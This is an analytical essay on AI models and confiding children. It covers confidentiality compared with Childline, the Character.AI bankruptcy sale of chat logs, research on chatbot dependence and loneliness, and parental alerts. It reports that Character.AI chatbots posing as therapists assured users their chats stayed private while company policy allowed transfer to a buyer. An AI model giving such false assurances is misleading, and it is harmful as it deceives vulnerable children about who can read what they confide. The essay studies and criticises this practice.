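One advantage of the assistant is that it can apply the same written rule in every conversation, whereas the centres in the 2007 sample differed seventeenfold. But if it makes a mistake, such as misreading a common piece of slang, it will repeat that mistake in every conversation, with no colleague to read the slang correctly.

A helpline's contact with a child is also more limited than an assistant's. A child who rings one knows what it is for, and the call ends. She can ring again, and Childline's counsellors can read the notes from last time, but the service isn't with her while she does her homework. Any privacy notice the girl clicked through in September, when she wanted help with fractions, will mean nothing to her now. A helpline can explain its promise of confidentiality when a child might confide, and the assistant would have to do so too.

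Another difference is that a chatbot company often earns money when a child comes back, whereas Childline is free and earns nothing. According to a US government court filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the app. Confidentiality can become part of the attraction. A promise that lets a frightened child speak also gives a lonely child a reason to tell the chatbot things she would otherwise have told a friend. A company might have a reason to prefer this second effect, which a helpline does not.

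The comparison is weakest on records. Childline doesn't record phone calls, and its number doesn't appear on phone bills. Counsellors write notes and can see the caller's number, or her IP address if she is online, but they don't learn her name unless she gives it. A judge can order Childline to hand over what it has, so even its confidentiality isn't absolute. The company that runs an assistant ordinarily holds every word the girl typed, attached to an account that may include her email address and her parents' bank card details.

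Courts can reach those records too. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order applied until September. The suit had nothing to do with children's secrets, but a girl who had deleted a conversation about her father would have been wrong to think it was gone.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company's records can also pass to a new owner. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it was seeking to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, and set an auction for 1 December.

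The assets included what people had told the chatbots. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to refuse the proposed terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reported more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, sometimes to characters posing as therapists. Each chat was tied to a profile and an IP address, and Character.AI had given some users a risk score. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported from court filings that the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had offered $10 million. The bidder had been formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Under the terms proposed at the time, it would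 not have had to keep the existing privacy protections.

That changed to some extent at the auction. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. User information will move with the platform so people can keep their accounts and chat histories. The company said that under-18 users' accounts and data would not transfer, that this was not a sale to a data buyer, and that the new owner would maintain its privacy standards. The court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

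If the court approves those terms, most of the children who gave their real age should be protected from this sale. But if a 13-year-old signed up as a 19-year-old, her account counts as an adult's and goes to the buyer with everything in it, unless the company has since worked out her age.

Courts can give users some protection in such a sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court had ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman to review any sale involving user data. Such an ombudsman reports to the judge on how a sale would affect people's privacy but, as the law firm Spencer Fane points out, cannot veto it.

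The chatbots had also been promising confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one that posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Smalley reported a similar case from a filing by the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department. When asked whether chats were private, the chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the company was sold. It had updated that policy on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer.

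A counsellor who made the same promise couldn't have kept it either if her employer were free to sell the notes. The model wrote what a therapist might say, but someone else decided what happened to the records. The Character.AI case shows that a child can confide in one company and later find that another holds the conversation. It doesn't show that a large assistant company is about to sell a child's chats, because Character.AI is a companion app and is bankrupt.

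When Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, it kindly let them go on reading their old conversations, which some of them treasured. But a year later those conversations were among the assets of a bankrupt company. A child who has to leave a service should be able to save a copy of her conversations and then have the company delete its own.

### What an assistant may truthfully promise

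An assistant can't promise the girl secrecy, because it doesn't control what happens to her words. It can tell her how the company currently handles them. If she asks whether it will tell anyone, it might say: "I can't promise to keep this secret. The company that runs me saves what you write, and people there might read it if it looks like someone's in danger. I can help you find someone who can keep more of it private."

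The company would have to change the second sentence to fit its own practice. If the girl's account may be linked to a parent's, the assistant also needs to mention the alerts. It needn't explain bankruptcy law to an upset 13-year-old who hasn't asked. It should mention her parents and the company's reviewers first, because they are the people most likely to affect her life this week. But if she asks whether anyone could ever see the chat, the answer should include a judge and a future owner of the company. It is never safe for the assistant to say "just between us", however natural it sounds.

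Some supporters will find this a poor imitation of Childline's promise. A company can keep a better promise, but only by changing what it does. It could keep under-18s' personal conversations out of model training and advertising. It could also commit in its terms never to pass them to a buyer, although the dispute over Character.AI suggests that such a commitment may end up before a bankruptcy judge. Deleting the conversations after a few weeks, unless the child chooses to keep them, would be safer because deleted records can't be sold.

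If the company deleted everything, including the note of the girl's plan, the assistant couldn't follow up. A girl whose father hits her may also one day want proof of what she wrote and when. The assistant can suggest that she give a copy to an adult outside the home, because a copy on her phone could be dangerous if her father checks it.

Until a company makes such changes, the assistant can point her to people who already offer more confidentiality. If she lives in Britain and wants to talk about her father without her parents hearing what she said, the assistant should tell her that Childline can promise this and that it can't do so itself. It should also explain the exceptions to Childline's promise in a sentence or two and offer her a supported handover.

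## Whether confiding in an assistant eases isolation or deepens it

Unlike a single call to Childline, the girl's conversations with her assistant can continue every night for a year. Those who want the assistant to withdraw expect this to leave her with fewer people in her life, while those who want it to keep talking hope it will help her until she has more. Both predictions concern lonely children over months, but most of the evidence so far comes from adults, short experiments or Reddit posts.

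### Three explanations for one pattern

Adolescents and young adults who had supportive conversations with chatbots reported more loneliness and less support from people than non-users did, according to research cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025). There are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is replacement, where the girl tells the assistant about the group chat, feels better, and no longer has much reason to tell the librarian. Another is compensation, where she has too few people and the assistant partly makes up for that, for example by listening at 11:40 at night. A third is selection, where lonely children use chatbots more because they have more empty evenings, and the chatbot makes little difference to their loneliness.

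These explanations can be true of different children, or of the same child at different times. An assistant might comfort a girl through a bad autumn, then make it easier for her to turn down an invitation in spring.

| Study design | Replacement predicts | Compensation predicts | Selection predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey at one time | Heavier users are lonelier | Heavier users are lonelier | Heavier users are lonelier |
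| The same children, followed for a year | Use rises, then contact with people falls | Contact falls, use rises, then loneliness eases | Contact falls, use rises, and loneliness stays as it was |
| A trial in which a random half get no chatbot | Chatbot users see less of other people | Chatbot users are less lonely, above all those with the fewest people | No difference |

A single survey can't distinguish between the three. Following the same children over time is better because it shows whether the loneliness or the chatting came first, although another event, such as a friend moving away, could cause both. A randomised trial in which one group goes without the chatbot avoids that problem, but the researchers also need to measure contact with people as well as loneliness. Otherwise, a child whose assistant has replaced a friend might report feeling less lonely and be counted as a success.

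### Which children prefer a chatbot that sounds like a friend

Kim and colleagues recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, through an online research panel. Every child read two short conversations in random order. In both, a student told a chatbot that their project group had ignored their ideas, a problem close to the girl's own, and the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the group again. One chatbot had a relational style and wrote that it cared, hated what had happened and was always there to listen. The other had what Kim and colleagues call a transparent style. It was polite and informative, and it pointed out that AI doesn't experience feelings.

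Of the 253 children who chose a style or rated the two equally good, 67% preferred the relational style and 14% the transparent one. Another 27 children wanted to chat with neither. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational style and 29% the transparent one. On five-point scales, the children felt closer to the relational chatbot (3.6 versus 2.8) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 versus 3.64).

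Children in Kim and colleagues' study rated the relational chatbot more helpful than the transparent one (4.29 versus 3.88), a wider gap than the one for trust. The difference was not statistically significant in a model that adjusted for the children's characteristics, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful. But with averages and spreads like these, a direct comparison of each child's two ratings would have found the difference significant. A company that dropped the friendly language might therefore lose some of the children it wanted to help.

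Children who preferred the relational style reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents rated their family relationships lower (46.6 on average, compared with 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical). Their depressive symptoms did not differ reliably from the other children's. The link with social isolation, the measure closest to having no one else to talk to, was borderline. Kim and colleagues give a p-value of 0.050 in the text and 0.029 in a caption, and no two groups differed reliably once they corrected for multiple comparisons. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent style, so every comparison with that group is imprecise.

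These results fit selection and compensation equally well, because both predict that children with weaker relationships will be drawn to a friendly chatbot, and they can't show what happens after that. The children read someone else's conversation in a 15-minute survey and never confided in either chatbot, so the study could measure which style appealed to them but not whether they would come to depend on it. The friendly style also appealed to most of the sample, so a preference for it is a poor way to identify the children at risk.

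### How teens describe dependence

Some teens who have used a chatbot for months have written about it on Reddit. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) searched the Character.AI forum for posts from January 2023 to early April 2025 that used words such as "addict", "attach" and "obsess", or the phrase "I can't live without". They used an OpenAI model to pick out posts that seemed to come from someone aged 13 to 17, then checked those by hand and kept 318.

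The researchers compared the posts with six signs psychologists use to recognise behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's life, changes their mood, takes more and more time to have the same effect, is distressing to stop, causes conflict, and returns after attempts to quit. Teens described patterns like these, along with lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. They had often started for support or creative play, and some because they lacked supportive people offline.

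One teen's story can fit all three explanations. A boy might download the app because he has no friends, feel better for talking to it, and then ignore the classmate who finally messages him. How teens stopped is just as hard to interpret. Many stopped when they noticed the harm, when the platform added restrictions, or when they went back to their offline lives. Compensation would predict the last, since someone who has people again needs the chatbot less. But a teen who gives up the chatbot also has more time for people, so it isn't clear which change led to the other.

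*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to come from teens, selected from 895,600 posts in 260 communities. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The writers described comfort, being recognised, exploring who they were and practising relationships. They also described dependence, trouble at school, and chatbots that had replaced people. They could feel guilt, a sense of obligation or grief even when they knew the chatbot was artificial.

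The mention of rehearsal is some support for having the assistant help a child practise what she will tell the librarian, but it doesn't show that teens who rehearse go on to have the real conversation.

Neither analysis can show how common dependence is, because both teams searched for posts that used the language of dependence. A teen who chats for ten minutes a day and thinks nothing of it has no reason to post, and one in real trouble may not post either. Most of the posts also concern companion apps, while the girl is using a homework assistant. The posts are most useful for identifying warning signs, such as losing sleep over the chats or trying several times to stop.

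### Experiments over days and weeks

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a seven-day experiment in which participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness fell gradually in the control group too, so the chatbot can't explain the whole improvement. The experiment measured relief straight after a chat, which matters to a girl who can't sleep, but it doesn't show whether she will be less lonely months later.

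*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their task nearly every day. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect on their relationships. This result doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Together with the seven-day experiment, it suggests that a chat may bring relief that doesn't build up from week to week.

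The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, scoring 1.95 against 1.46 after one week and 1.94 against 1.49 after two. This is evidence against the fear that a good listener will dull the loneliness that leads a child to try a different lunch table, at least over two weeks. But people who want company don't always seek it, and the chats may only have reminded users of what they lacked. Neither experiment set out to study children, let alone isolated ones.

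### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The largest of these experiments involved only adults. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people with an average age of 40 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

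By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with people. It looks as if the chatbot partly made up for a lack of company and partly replaced time with people. But every group used the chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the team adjusted for how they had started. But the participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. If a man's closest friend moved away in the second week, he would become lonelier and probably chat more, and adjusting for his loneliness in the first week wouldn't remove that. The two questions that the researchers had registered in advance also concerned voice and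 topic, not time spent, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

The comparison of topics is more informative because it was randomized. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. These results don't fit the simple idea that confiding makes people dependent, and a rule that let the girl discuss only fractions might not protect her from dependence.

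Adjusting for time spent chatting weakens the comparison, because the assigned topic affected that time. Participants who chose their own topics chatted for about 6.0 minutes a day, compared with 5.1. The personal prompts were also mild. In one, participants asked for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for, which is much less revealing than telling a chatbot something nobody else knows.

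These results are a poor guide to how an assistant would affect an isolated 13-year-old. Nearly half of the participants had full-time jobs and 38% were married. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show what three hours a night would do. Children are also still learning how to make friends, so the effects on them could be larger.

Replacement would also look different in a child who has nobody, because she would lose the chance to make friends rather than friends she already had. A four-week study that counted her conversations with people would record very few at both the start and the end, and its results might suggest that the assistant had done no harm.

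### A study of isolated children

A better study would follow such children for at least a school year. Each month, researchers would ask them whom they had talked to about something personal, how lonely they felt and how much they had told an assistant. The researchers could then compare each child's answers from month to month, so that lasting differences between families would matter less.

Character.AI's restriction on under-18s in November 2025 offered another chance to test this. Researchers who were already following some of its users could have compared them with similar teens on apps that stayed open to minors. Over the following months, the teens who lost their chatbots should have seen more of their friends if the chatbots had been replacing people, or become lonelier if the chatbots had been making up for a lack of people.

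Because a trial that left isolated children with no help would be hard to justify, a company could randomly give them one of two safe versions of its assistant. Both would listen and respond to danger in the same way, but only one would return to the question of whom the child might tell. After three months, researchers would count how many children in each group had confided in somebody new.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% would do so with the ordinary version and 30% with the other. A trial would need about 290 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Between 6% and 12% of children who use chatbots say they have no one else to turn to, so the researchers would have to approach roughly 5,000 to 10,000 users to find the 580 they need, and more if some declined. A large company could easily do this, but a university would find it difficult. Like the surveys,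 the trial would normally need parents' consent and would probably miss many children from unsafe homes.

Children's ratings of the assistant would be a poor substitute for that count, because most children in Kim and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that sounded like a friend.

### OpenAI's figures on teen use

OpenAI knows more than any outside researcher about how long teens spend with ChatGPT. It released its first figures on 7 October 2026, alongside study tools announced in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teens spend less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

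This is useful evidence against the idea that most teens spend their evenings with ChatGPT, but it gives little information about the few who have no one else. Suppose that 995 out of 1,000 teens use an assistant for 12 minutes a day and the other five use it for three hours. The average is 12.8 minutes, and it would rise only to 13.7 if those five doubled their use to six hours. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, too, most people chatted for a few minutes and a small number for far longer.

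The figure for long sessions is closer to what parents worry about, but it covers the wrong group. Two per cent of a million teens is 20,000, and some of them may have been finishing coursework or writing a story. The figure would not include a girl who writes for 20 minutes every night about things she tells nobody else. It would also leave out a 13-year-old whose account OpenAI treats as an adult's, if the company counted only accounts it had identified as teens'.

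*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has called "emotional overreliance" a "really common thing" among young people and that OpenAI is trying to study it. Minutes of use can't measure overreliance. OpenAI could instead look at teens who write that they have nobody else, and publish how many nights a week they return, whether that number grows over the months, and how often they later mention having told a person. It could publish only totals, without releasing anyone's conversations.

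### Memory, warmth, claims of feeling and break reminders

A company can't wait for a year-long study before deciding how its assistant will behave, but there is already a little evidence about some of its choices.

The relational chatbot that the children read about was warm, claimed to have feelings, and promised to be there at any time. Kim and colleagues varied all three together, so we can't tell which made the children feel close to it. They didn't test a chatbot that was warm but made no such claims, like the helping reply to the girl. To separate the effect of warmth from that of claiming feelings, researchers would need four versions, warm and neutral, each with and without the claims of feeling.

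Warmth by itself has not been shown to cause dependence. In the adult trial, people who used the expressive voice ended the month less dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text, though this advantage faded among those who talked for longer. Speaking differs from typing in many ways besides warmth, so this is only weak evidence that warmth is safe. It is still a reason not to make an assistant cold to try to protect the child, especially since children seem to find the colder style less helpful.

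OpenAI already bars its teen version from claiming feelings. Honesty alone justifies that rule, but it is less certain that the rule also reduces dependence. In the larger of the two Reddit analyses, people grieved for chatbots they knew to be artificial, so a child may become attached no matter how often the assistant reminds her that it is a program.

Memory could ease the girl's isolation or deepen it. It lets the assistant follow up on her plan, but it also builds a shared past that no new friend can match. Namvarpour and colleagues found that people mentioned memory when describing these relationships, and they recommend letting users control it. The proposal is reasonable, but it is based on people's accounts, and the study did not compare assistants with and without memory. A cautious company could store little more than the plan.

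In their study of the Character.AI forum, Namvarpour and colleagues also recommend making a chatbot easy to leave. This recommendation, too, is based on teens' accounts of how they stopped using one. But it has no downside for the child, and an assistant that pleads with a 13-year-old to stay up and talk is hard to defend whatever the results of a trial.

OpenAI, which made break reminders more frequent for teens in July, reports that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Geo News gives no figure for similar conversations without a reminder, and the reminder's effect depends on that figure. For example, if 480 of 1,000 long chats stopped within five minutes of a reminder, the reminder would have ended only 30 of them if 450 would have stopped anyway, but 380 if 100 would have. OpenAI could measure the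 effect by leaving the reminder out of a random share of long chats. It would also need to check what users did next, because a girl who closes the chat at midnight may go to sleep, open another app, or lie awake with nobody to talk to.

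## Whether children stop talking when they may be reported, and which adult to tell

An assistant and a system that alerts parents can both respond only to what a child writes. If the girl knows that writing about suicide may alert her mother, she may not write about it. Her mother then gets no alert, and the assistant has no chance to help. People who would keep her confidences expect this to happen often, while those who would alert her mother expect it less often or think the lives saved would justify it. The two sides also disagree about what to do when the adult who would get the alert is the one hurting her.

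### Promises of confidentiality from doctors

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) is one of the few randomised experiments on whether young people stop talking when what they say may be reported. It randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban high schools in California to hear one of three versions of a tape-recorded visit to the doctor. The doctor promised to keep everything private, promised privacy with exceptions, or didn't mention privacy.

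Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to tell the doctor about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The promises also raised the share who would go back to that doctor from 53% to 67%. That share was 72% among students who heard the promise without exceptions and 62% among those who heard the promise with exceptions.

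That ten-point gap seems to come from being honest about exceptions. An assistant can't truthfully promise complete secrecy, so it can only explain the exceptions or say nothing. In the same figures, 62% of students would return to the doctor who explained them and 53% to the doctor who said nothing. With fewer than 200 students in each group, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the explanation put students off more than saying nothing did.

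The students were judging an imaginary visit and had nothing at stake, and the experiment compared promising confidentiality with not mentioning it, not with warning that parents would be told. Still, its result fits later research on real patients. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of children and adolescents, reports that even a brief talk about privacy seems to make them more willing to raise sensitive subjects. It also reports that young patients tend to know exceptions exist, but not which topics a doctor may pass on to their parents. A patient who has to guess may stay quiet about things nobody would have reported.

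### Girls asked what they would do if parents were told

*Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (Reddy and colleagues, 2002) reports a spring 1999 survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. The survey asked what the girls would do if the clinic had to tell their parents when they asked for prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections.

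Eleven percent of the girls said they would stop or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections, although the survey specified that parents would be told only about contraceptives. Alerts limited to suicide and eating disorders might likewise lead some children to stop writing about other things, such as a crush or a night of drinking.

The Alan Guttmacher Institute, which supports reproductive-health choices, commissioned a later survey of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. According to Education Week (2005), the researchers concluded that notification laws would probably increase risky sex, pregnancies and infections. But MDedge reported that most girls said they would keep using the clinic or switch to methods such as condoms, and about 60% said their parents already knew they went there.

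Girls whose parents already know have little to lose if their parents are notified, so the girls who stop talking are likely to be mostly those whose parents don't know. A child who confides only in an assistant is nearly always in that group, whatever her secret is.

Teens also may not do what they say they would do. *Parental involvement laws and fertility behavior* compared minors with older women before and after some places began to require parents' involvement in a minor's abortion. Pregnancies among minors fell, apparently because minors used more contraception, and births didn't change measurably. These teens seem to have taken precautions so they wouldn't need an abortion their parents would hear about. A girl can't take precautions against suicidal thoughts in the same way, so the result is little evidence of whether she would confide in someone. It is still a reason to treat the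 59% as a measure of teens' fear rather than a prediction of what they will do.

### Suicidal thoughts that young people kept to themselves

In *Non-disclosing youth* (2022), McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues asked 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 whether they had told a mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts. All of them had had such thoughts and seen a professional in the past year. Thirty-nine percent had not told the professional, most often because they worried that it wouldn't stay confidential.

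More than half of those who had kept it from the professional had told somebody else. Those who had a better relationship with their therapist were more likely to have spoken up, but a single survey can't show whether trust led them to speak or speaking built the trust.

Other research suggests that fear of being reported explains only part of why children stay silent. Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, surveyed 154 American teens who had hidden suicidal thoughts from at least one person close to them. Twenty-eight percent had told no relative, friend or partner. The teens rated their reasons from 0 to 4. Wanting to cope alone (2.64 on average) and fear of a bad reaction (2.41) scored highest, while not wanting anyone to intervene scored 1.49. If children feel the same way about assistants, many of those who stay silent would still do so if alerts were abolished.

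Two choices in the study weaken that conclusion here. Spears and colleagues dropped the statement "I didn't want them tell someone else" from the scores because it didn't group statistically with the other reasons, so the ranking omits the fear in dispute. They also left out the seven teens most like the girl, who said they had nobody in their lives.

The same article cites an earlier finding by Fox and colleagues that teens with a history of treatment were more likely to tell a clinician about self-harm or suicidal thoughts when asked directly, though between 17% and 36% still didn't. This supports having the assistant ask, but the girl may be having such thoughts or harming herself even if she says no.

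### Trans Lifeline's study of crisis hotlines

In 2024 Trans Lifeline, the peer-support line that rejects rescue without consent, published *The Problem with 988*, a study of hotline use. Leigh, Latty and colleagues surveyed 210 adults in the United States who had been through a mental health crisis, or something close to one, in the past five years, and interviewed 26 people. Of those surveyed, 86 had talked to someone on a crisis hotline.

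The survey asked these 86 whether they would feel comfortable sharing how suicidal they were if they knew 911 could trace their location and send emergency responders. Fifty-four said no, 24 said yes and eight were unsure. One interviewee said they started every call by denying any danger, even when actively suicidal, so that the operator wouldn't call the police.

Yet 47 of the 86 said they would definitely or probably use a hotline again. So at least 15 must have given both answers, meaning they would call but wouldn't say how suicidal they were. This kind of silence would be hard for an AI company to notice, because the girl might keep writing every night about school and leave out only what would trigger an alert.

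Seventeen calls had led to an emergency response. Eleven callers had agreed to it, five had not, and one wasn't sure. Eleven of the 17 rated the response helpful and 12 rated it harmful, so at least six rated it both. For example, a caller may be glad to be alive but also have lost a job or come home afraid of the police.

The sample can't show how common any of this is. It included no children, and just over half the participants were transgender. The researchers recruited the first participants by email, text and social media, discarded 58% of the responses as fraudulent or unusable, and then recruited the rest, all people of colour, through their own networks. The researchers also campaign against interventions without consent. In most families, a visit from the police is more frightening than a text message to a mother. The study is good evidence that some people hide suicidal thoughts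 to avoid intervention, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how many teens would do so.

They did get figures on young people from the Trevor Project, a crisis line for LGBTQ youth, which said it had answered 265,148 calls from the start of 2020 to October 2022. It sent emergency services without the caller's knowledge or consent on 270 of those calls, or about one in 1,000, compared with one in 150 at the 988 centres described earlier. The fear of being reported can therefore affect many more callers than the reports do. A service may be able to ease some of that fear by publishing how rarely it breaks a confidence, and OpenAI could do the same for its alerts.

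### How much silence would cancel the benefit of alerts

Supporters of parental alerts can accept all of this evidence. They argue that confiding suicidal thoughts hasn't made the girl much safer if no adult ever finds out. It may then be worth losing some conversations if alerts from the others bring in a parent who keeps a child alive.

Whether they are right depends on how many children fall silent and on what the conversations would have achieved without an alert. In an invented example, 1,000 suicidal teens with linked accounts would confide in an assistant that sent no alerts, and it would persuade 300 of them to tell an adult. If the assistant also sent alerts, and these brought good help to half of the other 700, then 650 would get help, provided that none fell silent. About 54% of the teens would have to fall silent before the alerts did more harm than good.

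Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 teens have a linked account. The alerts bring help to 35 more teens, raising the total from 300 to 335. If teens without a linked account also believe the assistant will report them, the gain disappears once just over 10% of all 1,000 stop talking to it.

The calculation assumes that a teen who stays silent gets no help, although some would tell a friend, and it leaves out alerts that reach a violent parent. But it does suggest that a company could cheaply help by telling the model accurately whether an account is linked to a parent's, so that a girl without a linked parent doesn't stay silent for fear of an alert that nobody could receive. The assistant would still have to tell her about anything else the company might do, such as calling the authorities.

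### Data that would settle the question

OpenAI already has much of the data needed to measure whether teens disclose less when they may be reported. Its alerts about eating disorders began on 10 September 2026 and apply only to linked accounts. The company could count how often linked teens wrote about disordered eating in the months before and after that date, and compare the change with that among unlinked teens. If disclosures fell by a fifth among linked teens and stayed level among unlinked teens, the alerts would be the most likely cause, provided the linked teens knew about them.

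Those counts would miss a girl who had moved to another chatbot, so the company would also need to survey teens anonymously. It would have to follow up alerts by asking parents and teens separately whether the child saw a professional in the following month and still confides in anyone. Deaths are too rare to show a difference except in a very large study. Supporters of alerts would have the better case if disclosures fell by a fifth but most alerted families got help, while opponents would have the better case if disclosures fell by half and most alerts led only to an argument at home.

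A company could also run a modern version of the 1997 experiment. Ford and colleagues ended by asking for a statement that explains the exceptions without discouraging teens from talking. An assistant could randomly use one of several truthful explanations, and the company could see which was followed by the most disclosures.

### When a parent is the wrong person to tell

Even if few children fell silent, an alert could still reach the wrong adult. Sexual experiences online are a common case. *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026), from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, describes its survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Twenty-seven percent had had an online sexual interaction, and 15% of those children had confided in a chatbot or asked one for guidance afterwards, compared with 7% of children who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online.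 The 15% figure is rough because it represents only about 40 children.

Nearly half of the children who told nobody about the interaction said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged. A machine appeals to a child who feels that way, and he most wants to avoid a message to his parents. Thorn also found that children who had used an app or website before its minimum age were more likely to have had such an interaction (41% versus 13%). Some of them will have given chatbots a false age too, so the company may have no parent to alert.

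Suppose a 15-year-old boy has sent a picture of himself to someone he met online, who now threatens to show it to his school. He is gay, and his parents don't know. The threat alone wouldn't trigger an OpenAI alert, but if he wrote that he wanted to die, his father, whose account is linked to his, might get one. The alert wouldn't mention the picture, but his father would surely ask what was wrong.

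Some boys have good reason to dread that conversation. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked adolescent males who have sex with males whether they would join trials of drugs that prevent HIV. More than half worried that taking a daily pill would make their parents ask about their sex lives, and one thought he would "most likely be disowned" if he even mentioned the subject. But some parents would be far kinder than their sons expect.

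If the boy may die tonight and his father isn't violent, it would be hard to defend keeping the father in the dark.

His father can stay with him until morning, and that matters more tonight than keeping the secret. The alert should state the danger but not the reason for it, and the assistant can tell the boy that he doesn't have to explain the picture tonight. When the danger is less immediate, an adult he chooses himself will probably help him more.

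Parents may also react badly to learning that a child confides in a chatbot at all. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, used an OpenAI model to sort 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, including general assistants used for company or support. In communities for teenagers, 27% of posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit, compared with 5% in communities for parents. Sexual content came up as a risk in 47% of parents' posts and 6% of teenagers' posts.

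Berkane and colleagues attribute the gap to what a parent can notice. Hours of late-night use leave signs, and sexual messages stand out to a parent who reads the chat, but a complaint about a friend looks like any other conversation. This is a fair point in favor of alerts, because even a kind mother may never discover on her own that her daughter confides in an assistant.

But parents in the posts most often responded by restricting access (39%), for example by deleting the app. The next most common response was supervision (37%), which mostly meant reading the chats. A parent who gets an alert may do both the same evening, so the alert could include a request not to cut off access until the child has somebody else to talk to. Only 139 of the posts came from parents' communities, and some were about small children. Parents also tend to post when something has gone wrong, so most families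 may well react more calmly.

### Other adults and services

A company that doesn't want to rely on parents has several alternatives, and some of them need very little information about the child.

| Route | Who can start it | What the company must know | How it can fail | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contact the child names in advance | The company, once the child has named someone | The contact's details, and that the person is suitable and has agreed | The contact doesn't answer, tells the parents, or is unsafe | OpenAI offers it to adults, not to teens |
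| School counsellor | The child, or a company that has an arrangement with the school | Nothing if the child goes herself; otherwise her name and school | The school is closed, or the counsellor has to tell a parent | Many schools have one, and the child can go herself |
| Supported handover to a helpline | The child, with the assistant's help | Her country | She gives up while waiting, or someone overhears | Helplines exist; the assistant has to stay with her |
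| Child protection services | The child or an adult who suspects abuse | Her name, her address and what happened | They find too little to act on, and the parent learns that she talked | Yes |
| Police | Anyone | Where she is now | They can't find her, or they frighten her or make things worse | Yes |

Children may be less likely to stop talking if they can name a contact in advance than if the assistant would alert a parent, because they decide while calm who would be told. But a child with no other confidant may have no one to name. The company could let her leave the space blank and ask again later, for instance after she has talked to a librarian she could name.

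School staff are nearby, but students worry about who else at school will find out. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 68% had concerns about the privacy of a school health centre. The survey is old, but the worry is understandable in a school, where many people know each other. Before a child makes an appointment with a counsellor, the assistant should tell her what the counsellor may have to pass on.

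Child protection services can do things a helpline can't, such as visiting the home and, in serious cases, removing the child. But *Youth Perspectives of Neglect Signs and Help-Seeking* notes that many countries say their services lack the capacity or quality they need. It also notes that Israel requires every citizen to report suspected abuse by a parent or guardian.

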